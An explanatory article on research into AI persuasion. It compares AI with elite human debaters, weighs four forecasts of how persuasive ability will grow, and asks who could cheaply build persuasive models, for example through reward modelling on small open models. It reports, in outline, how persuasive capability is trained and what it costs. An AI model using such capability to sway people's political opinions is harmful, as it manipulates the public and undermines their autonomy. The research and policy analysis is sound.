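| New models may not beat human persuaders | AI beat elite debaters by 4.6 points in conversation |

The prediction about short messages has held up reasonably well. Readers were wrong to take it as a prediction about AI persuasion in general, because the gains came from conversation, prompts and post-training, which the experiment did not test.

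Sam Altman's 2023 prediction that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it reached general intelligence has partly come true. In text conversations with strangers, AI was more persuasive than every group of people it competed against, including world-champion debaters. But the people had to type, and AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared when researchers limited it to human speed and message length. The experiments also mostly covered policy opinions and small donations. AI was superhuman at persuasion in this setting, but the results don't show that it can persuade anyone of anything.

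The order of events is harder to judge, because AI's general abilities were also improving quickly. Anyone scoring the prediction would first have to define general intelligence.

More recent official forecasts put less weight on scale. AISI expects persuasive abilities to grow as models get larger, but perhaps more through better post-training. It stresses that the effect outside experiments is uncertain. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's wider report found that persuasiveness is increasing with scale and that targeted post-training can raise it further. Both statements are consistent with the data, but the finding about scale, read alone, might suggest a much steadier rise than the evidence supports.

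### Four forecasts compared

These results support four different forecasts for conversational persuasion. The table gives each forecast for a frontier model released two years after the last models on the scaling curve.

| Forecast | Change over two years | Main support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow gains from scale | about +2.2 pp, if compute grows fivefold a year | A clear slope among ten chat-tuned models | Companies' models show almost no slope |
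| Jumps from post-training | about +3 pp for an update like GPT-4o's, at no predictable time | Two versions of one model | A single pair of versions |
| Gains from general capability | No published way to calculate it | Newer models beat campaign advertisements when an older one had not | Grok 4 was strong on tests of knowledge but a weak persuader |
| Early plateau | Probably under 1 pp | The best-fitting curve for short messages, and theories of persuasion | Conversation data fit a straight line about as well as a curve |

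The first forecast is the easiest to quantify and is probably the best default when only a model's compute is known. It is a poor forecast for any particular company, because differences in post-training between companies can affect persuasiveness more than several years of scaling.

Post-training produced the largest known gain in persuasiveness, but we can't predict when further jumps will come, or even whether new post-training will raise persuasiveness. A company that trains its assistant to be more balanced or more cautious could make it less persuasive. Reward modelling also added little to companies' models, perhaps because their usual training methods leave less to gain. Hackenburg and colleagues still expect future advances to come more from post-training than from scale, and the data give this some support.

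If gains in general ability drive persuasiveness, as Chen and colleagues conclude, persuasion should have improved sharply after spring 2025. A rough comparison across studies shows little sign of this. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 11.76 points on average across all prompts, so it would probably have moved them 13 or more with the information prompt. In the later experiments against human persuaders, the models all used that prompt and averaged 13.9 points, though the conversations were longer and the issues were different. This suggests a gain of about a point at most. But the later average includes GPT-4o itself, so the newest models may have improved more.

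This comparison supports the plateau forecast more than the scaling data do. If a 14-minute text conversation can move the average person only about 14 to 16 points, then the best models of 2025 were already close to the limit, and later models would differ little from them. But the results would look the same if later models had improved only slightly for other reasons, such as companies' post-training choices. In that case, the next good update could still add several points.

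The forecasts can also be right at different times or for different models. Small open models are far from a plateau and would become more persuasive with more compute, better post-training or both. For the most persuasive company models, reasonable forecasts for the next two years range from no change to a gain of several points.

### Who could hold the capability?

Who can use AI's persuasive power depends on its source. If scale were the main source, the power would go to the few companies that can afford the largest training runs, and to those with access to their models. Even then, these companies would not keep their lead for long. Meta openly released Llama 3.1 405B, which has about the same estimated compute as GPT-4o, so anyone who can rent enough hardware can already run a model of that scale.

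Company post-training concentrates power more than prompting does, because companies keep their methods secret. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that actors with privileged access to such techniques could gain a substantial advantage in shaping public opinion. Customers can use the resulting model, but only on the company's terms. Any campaign can copy the published information prompt into an ordinary chatbot, though it would need to test the prompt first, since the same text made GPT-5 less persuasive.

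Reward modelling could make persuasive AI most widely available. It made Llama 3.1 8B, which anyone can download, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a model with an estimated 51 times as much compute. The main barrier is the cost of data. The 56,283 conversations used for the reward model would cost about $135,000 at the $2.39 each that an American team paid for conversations on Prolific. A political party or a government could easily afford that, but most individuals couldn't.

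AISI is trying to keep this barrier in place. Under its policy, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* shares only 24 example transcripts, partly because transcripts labelled with their effect on opinion could be used to train persuasion models. This makes the method more expensive to copy but doesn't prevent copying, because anyone can pay for new conversations.

Small models may need less data for narrower tasks. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* describes a 2022 experiment in which Mishra and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models of at most 500 million parameters to ask for donations. They rewarded the models for politeness and emotion as well as persuasion. The reported donation rate was 67%, but without the rate for an untrained model, we can't tell how much the training added. For short political texts, Hackenburg and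 colleagues found that 10,000 general training examples were enough, and they conclude that building a persuasive model is cheaper than many people had assumed.

With reward modelling, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, moved people 8.97 points, while the newer version of GPT-4o, the best company model, moved them 12.74 points. If companies' models keep improving, that gap will persist or widen. If they are near a plateau, small models will catch up, and reaching an audience will matter more than having the most advanced model.

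The researchers who tested AI against debaters suggest that wide access to cheap, skilled advocacy might also let small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. They add that even with equal access, if both sides of a campaign rely on the same few companies' models, those companies can influence the outcome by deciding which positions their models will argue for.
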